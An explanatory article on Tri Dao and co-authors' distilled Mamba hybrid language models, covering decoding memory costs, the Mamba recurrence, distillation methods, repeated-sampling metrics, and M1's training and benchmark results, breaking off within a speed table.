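# Tri Dao's distilled Mamba reasoning models and test-time compute

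## Up to 2024: why long answers are slow to generate, and the first distilled Mamba hybrids

Tri Dao's distilled Mamba reasoning models are small language models that Dao and several co-authors made in 2025 by converting Transformers, the standard design behind chatbots, into a faster design based on Mamba. A language model writes its answer as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On hard problems it tends to do better if it writes more tokens, either as longer working or as many separate attempts. Test-time compute is the computation used to write them. A converted model gets fewer problems right per attempt than the original, but it finishes each attempt sooner. In the 2025 papers, Dao and his co-authors examine whether the extra attempts can more than make up for the lost accuracy when both models get the same amount of time.

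Dao joined Princeton's computer science faculty in 2024, according to the university's *Tri Dao and Ellen Zhong named AI2050 Fellows by Schmidt Sciences*, and is co-founder and chief scientist of the cloud company Together AI. He has worked on both Mamba and Transformers: his homepage lists Mamba, which he designed with Albert Gu, and FlashAttention, a method for running Transformers quickly. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) worked out how to do the conversion in *The Mamba in the Llama*. Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised the question about equal time in *Thinking Slow, Fast* in February 2025, and two months later Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended it to a model trained in long reasoning in *M1*. Junxiong Wang, Daniele Paliotta and Dao co-wrote all three papers. Alexander Rush of Cornell co-wrote the first and third, and Gu co-wrote only the second.

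### Why decoding is slow

A Transformer can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, a stage called prefilling. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the processor has to fetch all the model's weights from memory, but it performs only one multiplication and one addition per weight. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that Nvidia's H100 processor can perform about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while decoding a single answer with two-byte weights requires only about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

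Generating many answers in a batch solves part of this, because the processor then fetches the weights once for all of them. But batching doesn't reduce the data that attention needs for each answer. An attention layer, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another, computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It matches the newest query against the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, weighted by the strength of each match. The model therefore has to keep every past key and value in a store called the KV cache, which the processor reads again at every step. Each answer has its own cache, so doubling the number of answers doubles the amount of cache data to read. With standard attention, processor utilization can drop to 7 per cent during decoding, according to work by Recasens and colleagues cited in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*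 (2025).

The sums are short for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the three-billion-parameter model from Meta that both 2025 papers converted. A copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, lists 28 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. With one key and one value for each head, at two bytes a number, every token leaves behind

$$2 \times 28 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 114{,}688 \text{ bytes},$$

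or about 115 KB. A batch of 512 answers, each 1,024 tokens long with its prompt, therefore needs about 60 GB. The weights take another 6 GB or so, and an H100 holds 80 GB. At the chip's 3.35 TB per second, reading 60 GB takes 18 milliseconds, and all that time goes into adding one token to each answer.

If only 6 of the 28 layers keep their attention, as in M1, the cache falls to about 13 GB. The other 22 become Mamba layers, each of which stores a fixed 3,072 × 16 numbers with M1's settings. At four bytes per number, these layers together take 4.3 MB per answer and roughly 2 GB for the batch, however long the answers are. The cache for the six attention layers still grows with answer length, but the total cache grows 4.7 times more slowly than in the original. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the original would need some 590 GB of cache and the hybrid about 126 GB. The conversion saves no memory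 on very short texts, because one Mamba layer's state takes as much room as the keys and values of 48 tokens in one attention layer.

When repeated sampling draws all 512 answers from the same prompt, however, good serving software can store the prompt's keys and values only once. If the prompt and each answer are 512 tokens long, this alone would cut the 60 GB to about 30 GB. The size of Mamba's advantage therefore depends on how well the Transformer's serving software handles shared prompts.

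### The Mamba recurrence, and where its weights can come from

Mamba belongs to the state space models, which summarise everything they have read in a state of fixed size. Dao (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, gives the rule by which Mamba-2, the second version, updates its state at each token:

$$S_t = \Delta_t\, v_t k_t^\top + a_t S_{t-1} .$$

The vectors $v_t$, $k_t$ and $q_t$ all come from the current token. The layer multiplies the old state $S_{t-1}$ by $a_t$, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the matrix $v_t k_t^\top$ scaled by $\Delta_t$. It then multiplies the new state by $q_t$ to get its output, $y_t = S_t q_t$. Since $a_t$ and $\Delta_t$ also depend on the token, the model can learn what to keep and what to let fade. If $a_t$ were 0.9 at every step, a token's contribution would shrink to 12 per cent of its original size after 20 steps.

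Attention looks quite different at first. Leaving out a scaling constant, its output is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \mathrm{softmax}_s(q_t^\top k_s)\, v_s .$$

The softmax exponentiates the matches between the query and the keys and rescales them so that they sum to one. For that it needs every individual match, and so every individual key. Take the softmax away and the query, which is the same in each term, comes out of the sum:

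$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s (k_s^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{s \le t} v_s k_s^\top\Big) q_t = S_t q_t .$$

The remaining term in the brackets is a running total, $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$. This is the Mamba-2 recurrence with $a_t$ and $\Delta_t$ both equal to one. Earlier work on linear attention had found this correspondence. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) extended it to states that decay.

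The Mamba papers mostly use C, B and x for the counterparts of attention's query, key and value. A trained Transformer already contains the matrices that turn each token into a query, key and value, so a converter can use them as starting values for the matrices that produce C, B and x. Attention also depends on its softmax, which this substitution removes. Wang and colleagues found that the substitution alone gives poor results, so they enlarged the state and then trained the new layers. A fixed-size state also loses detail, and Dao describes state space layers as weak at exact recall. Most designs of this kind therefore keep a few attention layers, and these mixed models are called hybrids.

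### What extra answers are worth

Speed helps accuracy only if further attempts at a problem turn up something new. The usual measure of this is coverage, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead draw a larger number N for each of M problems, count the correct ones, $C_i$ for problem i, and compute

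$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right).$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are right, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five miss both, so pass@5 is 78 per cent.

Coverage is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. Tests can check computer code, and proof checkers can check formal proofs. A word problem in mathematics has neither, so the user must choose among the answers. Majority voting, also called self-consistency and written maj@k, returns the most common of the k answers. In the example above, it would fail if any wrong answer came up three times. The alternative is a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The user can take the highest-scoring answer (best-of-N) or weight the votes by score.

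Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that small models could overtake large ones this way. They compared the models on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is correct. For the same number of arithmetic operations, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters always had higher coverage than the 70-billion version on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and on the formal proofs of MiniF2F. The large model almost always won on the programming contests of CodeContests. Picking out a correct answer proved much harder than generating one. On MATH, the small model's coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.4 per cent with 10,000, while the best gain from voting or a reward model over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Brown and colleagues call the number of operations a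 crude measure of cost. It is a poor measure for decoding, which is mostly spent waiting for memory, and the 2025 Mamba papers measure time instead.

### The Mamba in the Llama

In 2024 there were no good Mamba models on which to test that idea. Training one from scratch costs about as much as training a Transformer, and the best Transformers were well ahead. Wang and colleagues avoided that cost by distillation, training a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Their first teachers were Zephyr-7B, a chat version of Mistral 7B, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

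They replaced attention layers with Mamba layers that used the copied weights, and kept the rest of the network. Only the parameters that control the decay and the step size were new. Some student models kept half of the attention layers, others a quarter, an eighth or none. To reach a quarter, the team replaced every second attention layer, trained the model, then replaced half of the remaining attention layers and trained it again. In the first stage of training, the students learned to match both the text of answers generated by the teacher and the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The feed-forward layers, which the team assumed hold most of the knowledge, stayed frozen during this stage. Two further stages trained the students on collections of instructions and answers, and on pairs of better and worse answers.

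The whole process used 20 billion tokens, and each hybrid took less than five days to train on eight A100 processors. Nvidia's hybrid Mamba-2 model, which the distilled hybrids beat on several tests, was trained on more than 3 trillion tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates the efficiency of distillation, because the distilled hybrids also benefited from the earlier training of their teacher models.

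The results for the students of Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how each cut in attention affected performance. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to GPT-4's, with a correction for length. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems.

| Attention layers kept | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the teacher) | 8.00 | 22.9 | not given |
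| 50% | 7.35 | 29.6 | 67.9 |
| 25% | 6.86 | 25.9 | 40.6 |
| 12.5% | 6.46 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| None (Mamba-2 layers) | 5.64 | 14.5 | not given |

The paper's abstract describes the model with a quarter of its attention as comparable to the original in chat, but the best scores it quotes, 7.35 and 29.6, belong to the model that kept half. The quarter-attention model scored more than a full point below the original on MT-Bench, so the match is looser than the abstract suggests. The students' lead over the teacher on AlpacaEval doesn't show that Mamba layers are better than attention, because the students had two extra rounds of tuning after the copying and the teacher did not.

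The evidence that the method works is stronger. When a half-attention student of Zephyr started from random weights instead of copied ones, with the same training otherwise, it scored 1.04 on MT-Bench instead of 6.69, and 26 per cent instead of 48 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25. Deleting the Mamba layers and keeping only the remaining attention did just as much damage, so the Mamba layers were contributing substantially to the model's performance. Stepwise replacement mattered far less. It improved the quarter-attention model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 2.29 to 2.20, and the 2025 papers dropped it.

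Wang and colleagues also wanted to speed up Mamba's decoding further with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model's weights have to be read from memory anyway, so checking four tokens takes little more time than producing one, and every correct guess saves a step. After a wrong guess, the large model must go back to the last good token. A Transformer does that by ignoring the end of its KV cache, but a Mamba layer has already blended the rejected tokens into its state and cannot remove them. Saving a copy of the state at every token would bring back the memory traffic that Mamba is designed to avoid.

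Their method saves one earlier state and recomputes from it whatever the accepted tokens require, all inside a single GPU program. On an H100, this raised a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba to 421 tokens per second, 1.85 times its ordinary speed, and a 7-billion-parameter one to 272, twice its ordinary speed. The introduction gives over 300 for the larger model, which the results table does not support. The distilled hybrids, tested on an older consumer GPU, gained less in most cases. Those distilled from Zephyr ran 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast, and those from Llama about 1.6 times. All these figures compare a model with itself without speculation, so they do not measure how much faster a hybrid is than the Transformer it came from.

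The experiments did not test long mathematical reasoning. The students trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Some could find a planted sentence in 16,000 tokens of filler without error, but that is a different skill from sustaining an argument over that length. GSM8K was the only maths test, and each model gave one answer per problem, always choosing the likeliest next token, so repeated sampling was not tested either. Reducing attention from half of the layers to a quarter lowered the MT-Bench score by 7 per cent and the GSM8K score by 40 per cent, a discouraging result for anyone hoping to remove most of the attention. The three-billion-parameter hybrid in M1 kept even less, with attention in 6 of 28 layers, or 21 per cent.

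## February 2025: more answers from a weaker but faster model

A converted model that loses accuracy when its attention layers are replaced can make up for it only by using its speed to generate more answers. Paliotta and colleagues tested whether this works in a paper for a reasoning workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Their teachers were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. From each they made a pure Mamba student with no attention layers, called Llamba, and a hybrid, called MambaInLlama after the 2024 method. Each conversion used 8 billion tokens of training text, compared with 20 billion in 2024.

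### Replacing all the attention

In a pure student there is no attention left to fall back on, so the new layers have to imitate the old ones closely. The Llamba models learn to do this through MOHAWK, a three-stage procedure that Bick, Li and colleagues introduced in *Transformers to SSMs* (2024). The procedure relies on the fact that both kinds of layer amount to a square table of weights. The entry in row t and column s is the weight that token t gives to the earlier token s. Attention gets this number from its softmax. MOHAWK's variant of Mamba-2 drops the step size $\Delta_t$, and its entries are

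$$M_{ts} = a_t\, a_{t-1} \cdots a_{s+1}\; q_t^\top k_s \qquad (s \le t),$$

the match between the two tokens, faded by every decay factor in between.

In the first stage, matrix orientation, each Mamba layer trains to minimize the squared differences between the entries of its table and the teacher's. Each layer gets the same input as the teacher's corresponding layer, so errors in one layer don't affect the training of the next, and all the layers can train in parallel. The second stage, hidden-state alignment, repeats this for the output of the whole attention or Mamba block. In the third stage, the team copies the teacher's remaining weights, such as those of the feed-forward layers, and trains the complete student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

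In *Transformers to SSMs*, the first two stages used 240 million of the 3 billion tokens. The student averaged 62.6 per cent on six tests of common sense and language understanding. Its teacher, the small Transformer Phi-1.5, averaged 64.9, and the best comparable Mamba trained from scratch averaged 59.7 using a hundred times as much training text.

*Llamba* (Bick, Katsch and colleagues, 2025), which came out in the same month as the Paliotta paper, applied MOHAWK to the Llama models using general-purpose text. Its 3B student averaged 63.9 on eight tests, compared with 61.9 for the teacher, but scored 52.7 on MMLU, compared with the teacher's 60.4. Paliotta and colleagues used the same design but included maths in the last stage. They call their larger pure student Llamba-4B, although its teacher is the 3B Llama.

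### Keeping some of it, and what reverse KL does

The hybrids start from the teacher's query, key and value weights, as in 2024. This time the team replaced all the chosen layers in one step and trained the students using reverse KL divergence as the loss.

A KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it isn't symmetrical. Write $T_j$ for the probability the teacher gives to token j and $S_j$ for the student's. The two versions are

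$$\text{forward: } \sum_j T_j \log \frac{T_j}{S_j}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_j S_j \log \frac{S_j}{T_j}.$$

Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice matters only when it can't. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 49.5 per cent each and a third token 1 per cent, and compare two imperfect students:

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
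| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 33.3% each | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Forward KL penalizes the student that assigns almost no probability to one of the teacher's two good tokens, while reverse KL penalizes the one that puts a third of its probability on a token to which the teacher assigns almost none. One bad token can ruin the rest of a long calculation, which is a reason to prefer reverse KL for maths.

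Specialists disagree about whether forward or reverse KL works better. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a recent shift towards reverse KL because of its stronger results. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends forward KL, which gave a student a cross-entropy of 2.42, compared with 2.70 for reverse KL (lower is better). But this measure favours forward KL, because cross-entropy on ordinary text rewards a model for covering everything that might come next, which is what forward KL trains it to do.

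Repeated sampling raises a further worry, because a second attempt is useful only if it can differ from the first. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) trained a small Transformer on maths problems with each loss and measured its entropy, meaning how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Forward KL raised the entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher they tried. If hybrids behave the same way, reverse KL improves the typical answer but makes the rare answers that coverage depends on less likely. The two families of 2025 students can't settle this, because they differ in architecture and training stages as well as in loss. The pure students were trained with MOHAWK, whose last stage uses cross-entropy with the teacher, which is forward KL plus a constant.

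### The last-stage data mattered more than expected

The final stage for Llamba-1B used OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions. When Paliotta and colleagues replaced it with OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of instructions and answers, accuracy on the MATH test fell by more than 10 points. Scores rose by more than 5 points on MMLU and by half a point on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, so anyone choosing between the two versions by the usual general tests would have picked the one that was worse at maths.

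The stages of MOHAWK showed the same split. General scores had already improved a good deal after the second stage, but maths scores jumped only in the third. Copying the teacher's layers evidently does not transfer its mathematical reasoning, at least not with so few tokens. The split also means that the finished students are specialists, so a good score on MATH is weak evidence that they kept the teacher's other abilities.

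That could make the comparison unfair, since the students had extra training on maths data and the teachers did not. The team therefore fine-tuned the teachers on the same data, but this barely changed their results. This control is one of the paper's better features because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation for any lead the students have in maths, which is the extra training.

### The speed test

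The team timed how long the models took to generate 512 tokens from a 512-token prompt on a single H100, at various batch sizes. The students were up to 3.7 times as fast as the 1B teacher and up to 4.2 times as fast as the 3B one. The gap was wider for 512 answers, which took the 3B hybrid 11.6 seconds and its teacher 58.8. The teacher ran out of memory at that batch size and had to generate the answers in two batches.

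Oddly, the hybrids were slightly faster than the pure Mamba students. Paliotta and colleagues attribute this to Llamba's larger state, which has 64 numbers per channel compared with 16 in the hybrids, and to its larger projection matrices.

### When speed makes up for accuracy

Take one problem. The teacher solves it with probability p on each attempt, the student with a lower probability q, and the student makes r attempts in the time the teacher needs for one. If the attempts are independent, the teacher fails k times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. In the same time the student fails every one of its attempts with probability $(1-q)^{rk}$. The student therefore has the higher coverage if

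$$(1-q)^r < 1-p .$$

The condition doesn't depend on k, so on a single problem the same model leads at every time budget. When p and q are small, the condition is roughly $rq > p$, so a student that is 4.2 times as fast as the teacher needs to be right only about a quarter as often to match it.

Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem 2 per cent of the time and the student 1.2 per cent. With 10 attempts, the teacher has an 18 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. The student gets 42 attempts, which give it a 40 per cent chance, more than double the teacher's.

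The student needs a higher q on easier problems: q must exceed 15 per cent if the teacher is right half the time, and 42 per cent if the teacher is right 90 per cent of the time. But both models soon find a correct answer on easier problems, so it matters little which is ahead.

The argument has two limits in practice. First, the factor r varies with batch size. It is largest in big batches, where the KV cache dominates memory traffic, and would be much smaller for a user who wants only ten answers to one question, although a server working on many questions at once can still fill its batches. Second, benchmark averages hide differences between problems. If the conversion has wiped out a skill, q is zero for the problems that need it, and more speed won't help. Two student models with the same average accuracy can therefore have very different coverage after a hundred attempts, so the comparison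 needed an experiment.

### Why voting gains less

The condition above concerns only coverage. In the illustration, at most one or two of the student's 42 attempts are correct. A proof checker would find them, but a majority vote would almost certainly return a wrong answer.

Voting can fail even when the right answer is fairly common. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. With 20 attempts, coverage is 99.9 per cent, but the vote is more likely to return the common wrong answer than the right one. As the number of attempts grows, the vote's chance of being right falls towards zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) states the general rule that voting accuracy converges to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

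A faster model reaches this ceiling sooner, but its speed doesn't raise the ceiling. So if conversion has lowered the student's ceiling, the student should do better when time is short, but the teacher should overtake it later, however fast the student is.

A reward model can raise this limit. In the example, suppose it gives the right answer an average score of 0.8 and the common wrong one 0.5. Weighted by score, the right answer collects 0.24 per attempt and the wrong one 0.20, so the right answer wins the vote. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that weighting raises the limit as long as the reward model scores correct solutions higher on average. The weighted vote still has a limit, which depends on both the language model and the reward model.

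Later work suggests that the problem is common for small models. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorts questions by difficulty and finds that voting helps on easy ones and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts on most hard science problems. There is also no low-compute way to know when to vote, since neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens was a reliable guide. A fast student has the most coverage to gain on hard problems, but voting is least able to turn that gain into correct answers there.

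### Results on MATH-500 and GSM8K

The team tested all the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 500 random problems from GSM8K. Answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long. Besides coverage and majority voting, the team used weighted best-of-N, their name for a vote weighted by reward scores. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored each solution step by step, and the team used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution.

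The coverage results largely matched what the condition predicts. The students had slightly lower coverage than their teachers when both generated the same number of answers, but much higher coverage on both tests when given the same time. Pure and hybrid students reached a given coverage in nearly half the time their teachers took. That saving is smaller than the fourfold difference in raw speed, probably because the students need extra attempts and their speed advantage shrinks in smaller batches.

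With both majority voting and weighted best-of-N, the students were more accurate than the teacher of the same size at shorter time budgets and less accurate at longer ones. *Thinking Slow, Fast* presents the students in its abstract as scaling past their teachers in both coverage and accuracy under fixed time budgets, but for accuracy, between models of equal size, this holds only at the shorter budgets.

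Paliotta and colleagues answer by comparing models of different sizes. The 3B hybrid is both faster and more accurate than the 1B teacher, so a user who has reached the limits of the 1B hybrid can move up to the 3B hybrid instead of going back to a Transformer. This is a fair point about practical use, and it shows a real benefit of the faster design. It doesn't hold for large budgets, where Llama-3B remained the best choice. The team conjectures that a larger student would beat it, but didn't build one.

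The coverage results favoured small models even more. The 1B models had the best coverage for most time budgets, though they were far behind the 3B models under majority voting. A small model often produces the right answer in at least one of its attempts, but that answer is less often the most common one. The team concludes that small, fast models suit code and formal proofs, where a program can check every answer, and that better reward models could close the gap elsewhere. Both suggestions are plausible, but the experiments didn't test code or formal proofs.

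After distillation, the team fine-tuned the hybrids for two epochs with 8 billion tokens from OpenMathInstruct-2. This raised both coverage and voting accuracy, in some cases above those of the original Llama models, so part of the accuracy gap came from too little training rather than from the missing attention. With this extra step, the conversion requires more than the original 8 billion tokens. Junxiong Wang has released two of the hybrids on Hugging Face: *MambaInLlama1B_Distill_MATH* and, with the extra fine-tuning, *MambaInLlama3B_SFT_MATH*.

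### How fair was the clock?

These comparisons all depend on timings that leave several things out. The omission of prefilling matters least. Paliotta and colleagues excluded it because the time it takes depends on how much the prompts in a batch overlap, and they were interested in many answers to one prompt. Processing a single prompt once adds very little to the time for 512 answers. But by the same reasoning, the teacher should have been timed with the shared prompt stored only once.

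Serving engines such as vLLM, programs built to run Transformers efficiently for many requests, can do this. The baseline Llama used FlashAttention-2 and PyTorch's compiler but no such engine, which left room for it to run faster. By a rough calculation, reading the 3B teacher's weights and cache at the H100's full memory speed would take about 9 seconds for all 512 answers in two batches, while the measured time was 58.8 seconds. By the earlier memory calculation, the full batch should also have fitted on the chip, so the teacher needed a second batch partly because of the software. Better software would speed up the hybrid too, and no real program reaches the theoretical limit, but a factor of five measured this way is weak evidence about the architectures themselves.

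The authors concede part of this, saying that they tried to use roughly equivalent implementations, that faster ones exist for Transformers, and that similar improvements were not readily available for Mamba. Their choice is defensible as a comparison of two designs at a similar stage of engineering. But the extra engineering behind Transformers is a real advantage for somebody deciding which model to run, and a test for that purpose should count it.

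The authors chose 512 tokens to match the usual length of answers on these tests. If anything, this probably worked against the students, because Mamba's speed advantage grows with length. But a weaker model may ramble, and if the students' answers were longer than the teachers', timing both at 512 tokens would make the students look faster than they were.

The time budgets count only the generation of answers, but weighted best-of-N also needs a reward model to score every answer. The reward model has 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest teacher. At the H100's peak rate, running a model of that size over 512 texts of 1,024 tokens takes about 8.5 seconds. Scoring takes up a larger share of the total time when the student generates faster, so adding that to both models' times would cut the 3B hybrid's lead from 5.1 times to 3.3.

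## April to September 2025: the M1 reasoning model

The February models wrote short answers, and the Transformers in the speed test ran without a serving engine. M1, which first appeared in April 2025, is a hybrid reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers, trying several approaches and going back over its mistakes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had drawn wide attention to reasoning models in January with R1. Wang and colleagues timed M1 against Transformers running on the serving engine vLLM.

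A hybrid's smaller cache should help with long answers, but its fixed-size states may lose a number that a step thousands of tokens later depends on. Until M1, it was unclear whether hybrids could reason at that length.

### How the team made M1

M1 has about 3 billion parameters and starts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It keeps six attention layers, spread among 22 Mamba layers that start from the weights of the attention layers they replaced, as in the 2024 method. In Llama, three query heads share each key and value head, which keeps the KV cache small. Mamba layers have no KV cache to shrink, so the team added two linear layers that widen the copied keys and values from 1,024 numbers per token to 3,072.

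With a state size of 16, each Mamba layer stores only 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 numbers in its state. Linear attention with Llama's 24 heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers, would store 24 × 128 × 128 = 393,216, eight times as many. The smaller state makes decoding faster but leaves less room for information from a long chain of reasoning.

The team first distilled the model from Llama, again using reverse KL as the loss. Packing several examples into each training sequence of 8,192 tokens gave much better results for the same number of steps, as expected, since each step covered more text. The team then trained the model on two passes over the ordinary worked solutions in OpenMathInstruct-2. Finally, they trained it on five passes over about 10 billion tokens of reasoning traces, which are problems together with a reasoning model's full working. R1 wrote some of the traces, and larger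 Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's output wrote the rest. The team allowed up to 24,576 tokens per trace, enough for 99 per cent of them.

The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. The team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek's earlier work on maths. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, eight in this case, and each answer earns a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

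$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)} .$$

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore works only if the model already answers correctly some of the time.

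M1's version of GRPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,\hat A(s,a)\right] + \eta\, H(\pi_\theta),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the next token a, given the text so far s, under the model that wrote the answers, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is its probability under the updated model. Standard GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts away from its starting point. The team dropped the penalty because it made training unstable. They added the last term, an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping several next tokens likely. That should keep its attempts varied, which helps repeated sampling and works against the narrowing effect of reverse KL. The paper gives no results without the bonus, so its actual effect is unknown.

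After 50 steps the team kept the checkpoint with the highest reward. They also measured accuracy after each stage, on MATH-500 and on AIME24, the 2024 papers of a hard American school competition. The April and September versions of the paper give different results for AIME24:

| After this stage | MATH-500 | AIME24, April | AIME24, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from Llama | 38 | 0 | 0 |
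| Ordinary maths solutions | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning traces | 74 | 17 | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 82 | 23 | 28 |

### Where the reasoning came from

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, and M1 could not solve AIME problems until it trained on the reasoning traces. Distilling Llama into the hybrid produced a working language model, which then learned long reasoning by imitating text from much larger models. The paper's abstract describes distillation from existing reasoning models, but this applies only to the third step, where M1 trained on those models' text, not their probabilities.

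The team also tried distilling directly from a reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen Transformer that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. After distillation and fine-tuning on the same traces, the hybrid scored 38 per cent on MATH-500 and 3.3 per cent on AIME24. Wang and colleagues suggest that 10 billion tokens are too few to transfer reasoning skills from a Transformer to Mamba. That may be right, but the cause is uncertain because this run also used a teacher half the size and skipped the training on ordinary maths.

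They had considered another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, as the first teacher but ruled it out because it predicted the training text poorly. On that text, OpenMathInstruct-2, which a Llama model generated, its cross-entropy was above 1.8, compared with 0.5 for the Llama models. The Llama models therefore assigned the actual next token a probability of about 61 per cent on average (a geometric mean), and the Qwen model less than 17 per cent. Using a Qwen teacher would require text generated by a large Qwen model, which the team left for later work.

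The paper says M1 was trained on fewer than 50 billion tokens, compared with more than 1 trillion tokens of maths for the Qwen model. Five passes over 10 billion tokens alone make 50 billion, so the total apparently counts repeated text only once. It also excludes the teacher's own training, as with the 2024 hybrids.

### Accuracy, and how it changed between versions

The team compared M1 with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B because nobody had released an R1-style model with 3 billion parameters. They tested the models on AIME24, AIME25, MATH-500, AMC23 (an easier competition), and OlympiadBench (a collection of olympiad problems). Each model could write up to 32,000 tokens per answer, and the single-answer scores are averages over 64 runs.

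| Test | M1, April | M1, September | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| AIME24 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| MATH-500 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| AMC23 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.6 | 47.3 | 43.3 |
| AIME25, vote of 32 | 30.8 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| AIME24, vote of 32 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| MATH-500, vote of 32 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 91.0 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Even with 64 runs, random sampling can move a score by about a point, and a different set of 30 problems could move it much further. M1's leads of 0.5 and 0.1 points on the two AIME tests are therefore too small to show that it is better. Its only clear lead is four points on OlympiadBench.

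M1's AIME24 score rose too much between April and September for sampling noise to explain, so the model itself must have changed. The most likely reason is more data, since Wang and colleagues used 8 billion tokens of traces in April and 10 billion in the later versions. The results for each training stage fit this explanation. AIME24 accuracy after training on the traces rose from 17% to 22% between versions, while reinforcement learning added 6 points both times. However, the MATH-500 scores are identical in both versions at every stage, which would be odd for a retrained model. Perhaps the team did not repeat the MATH-500 tests.

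In an intermediate version of the paper, Wang and colleagues updated the scores in the tables but left the old ones in the introduction. The September text still describes M1 as slightly worse than its rival on AIME24, although the table now gives them equal scores. The model's Hugging Face card, *M1 3B*, differs again, with 28.5 on AIME24 and 84.0 on MATH-500.

The abstract's claim that M1 matches R1-distilled models of similar size was generous in April, when M1 trailed by about six points on AIME24 and seven on AMC23, but it is fair for the September model. The abstract also reports that M1 outperforms earlier linear RNNs, the wider family that includes Mamba, but the results tables compare M1 only with Transformers.

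Equal scores don't show that replacing attention didn't hurt performance. M1 has twice as many parameters as DeepSeek's small Qwen model and was trained with reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek used only fine-tuning. The M1 paper cites DeepScaleR, a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that was also trained with reinforcement learning, but doesn't compare M1 with it. The cleanest test would be to train Llama-3.2-3B on the same traces and with the same reinforcement learning. In February, the team had fine-tuned the teachers on the students' data for this reason, but M1 has no such control.

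Using a larger model also remains a serious alternative to generating more answers. The April table, unlike the September ones, included DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama, also trained on R1's traces, which scored 50.4 on AIME24 with a single answer. M1 needed a vote of 32 answers to reach 50.5. If the two models write answers of similar length, the larger one would reach that score in less total generation time even if each of its tokens took ten times as long.

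### Speed by batch size

The team generated 4,096 tokens from a 256-token prompt on an H100, forcing every model to continue to the full length. Both Transformers ran on vLLM 0.6.3. The numbers show how many times as fast M1 was:

| Answers at once | Against Llama-3.2-3B | Against R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
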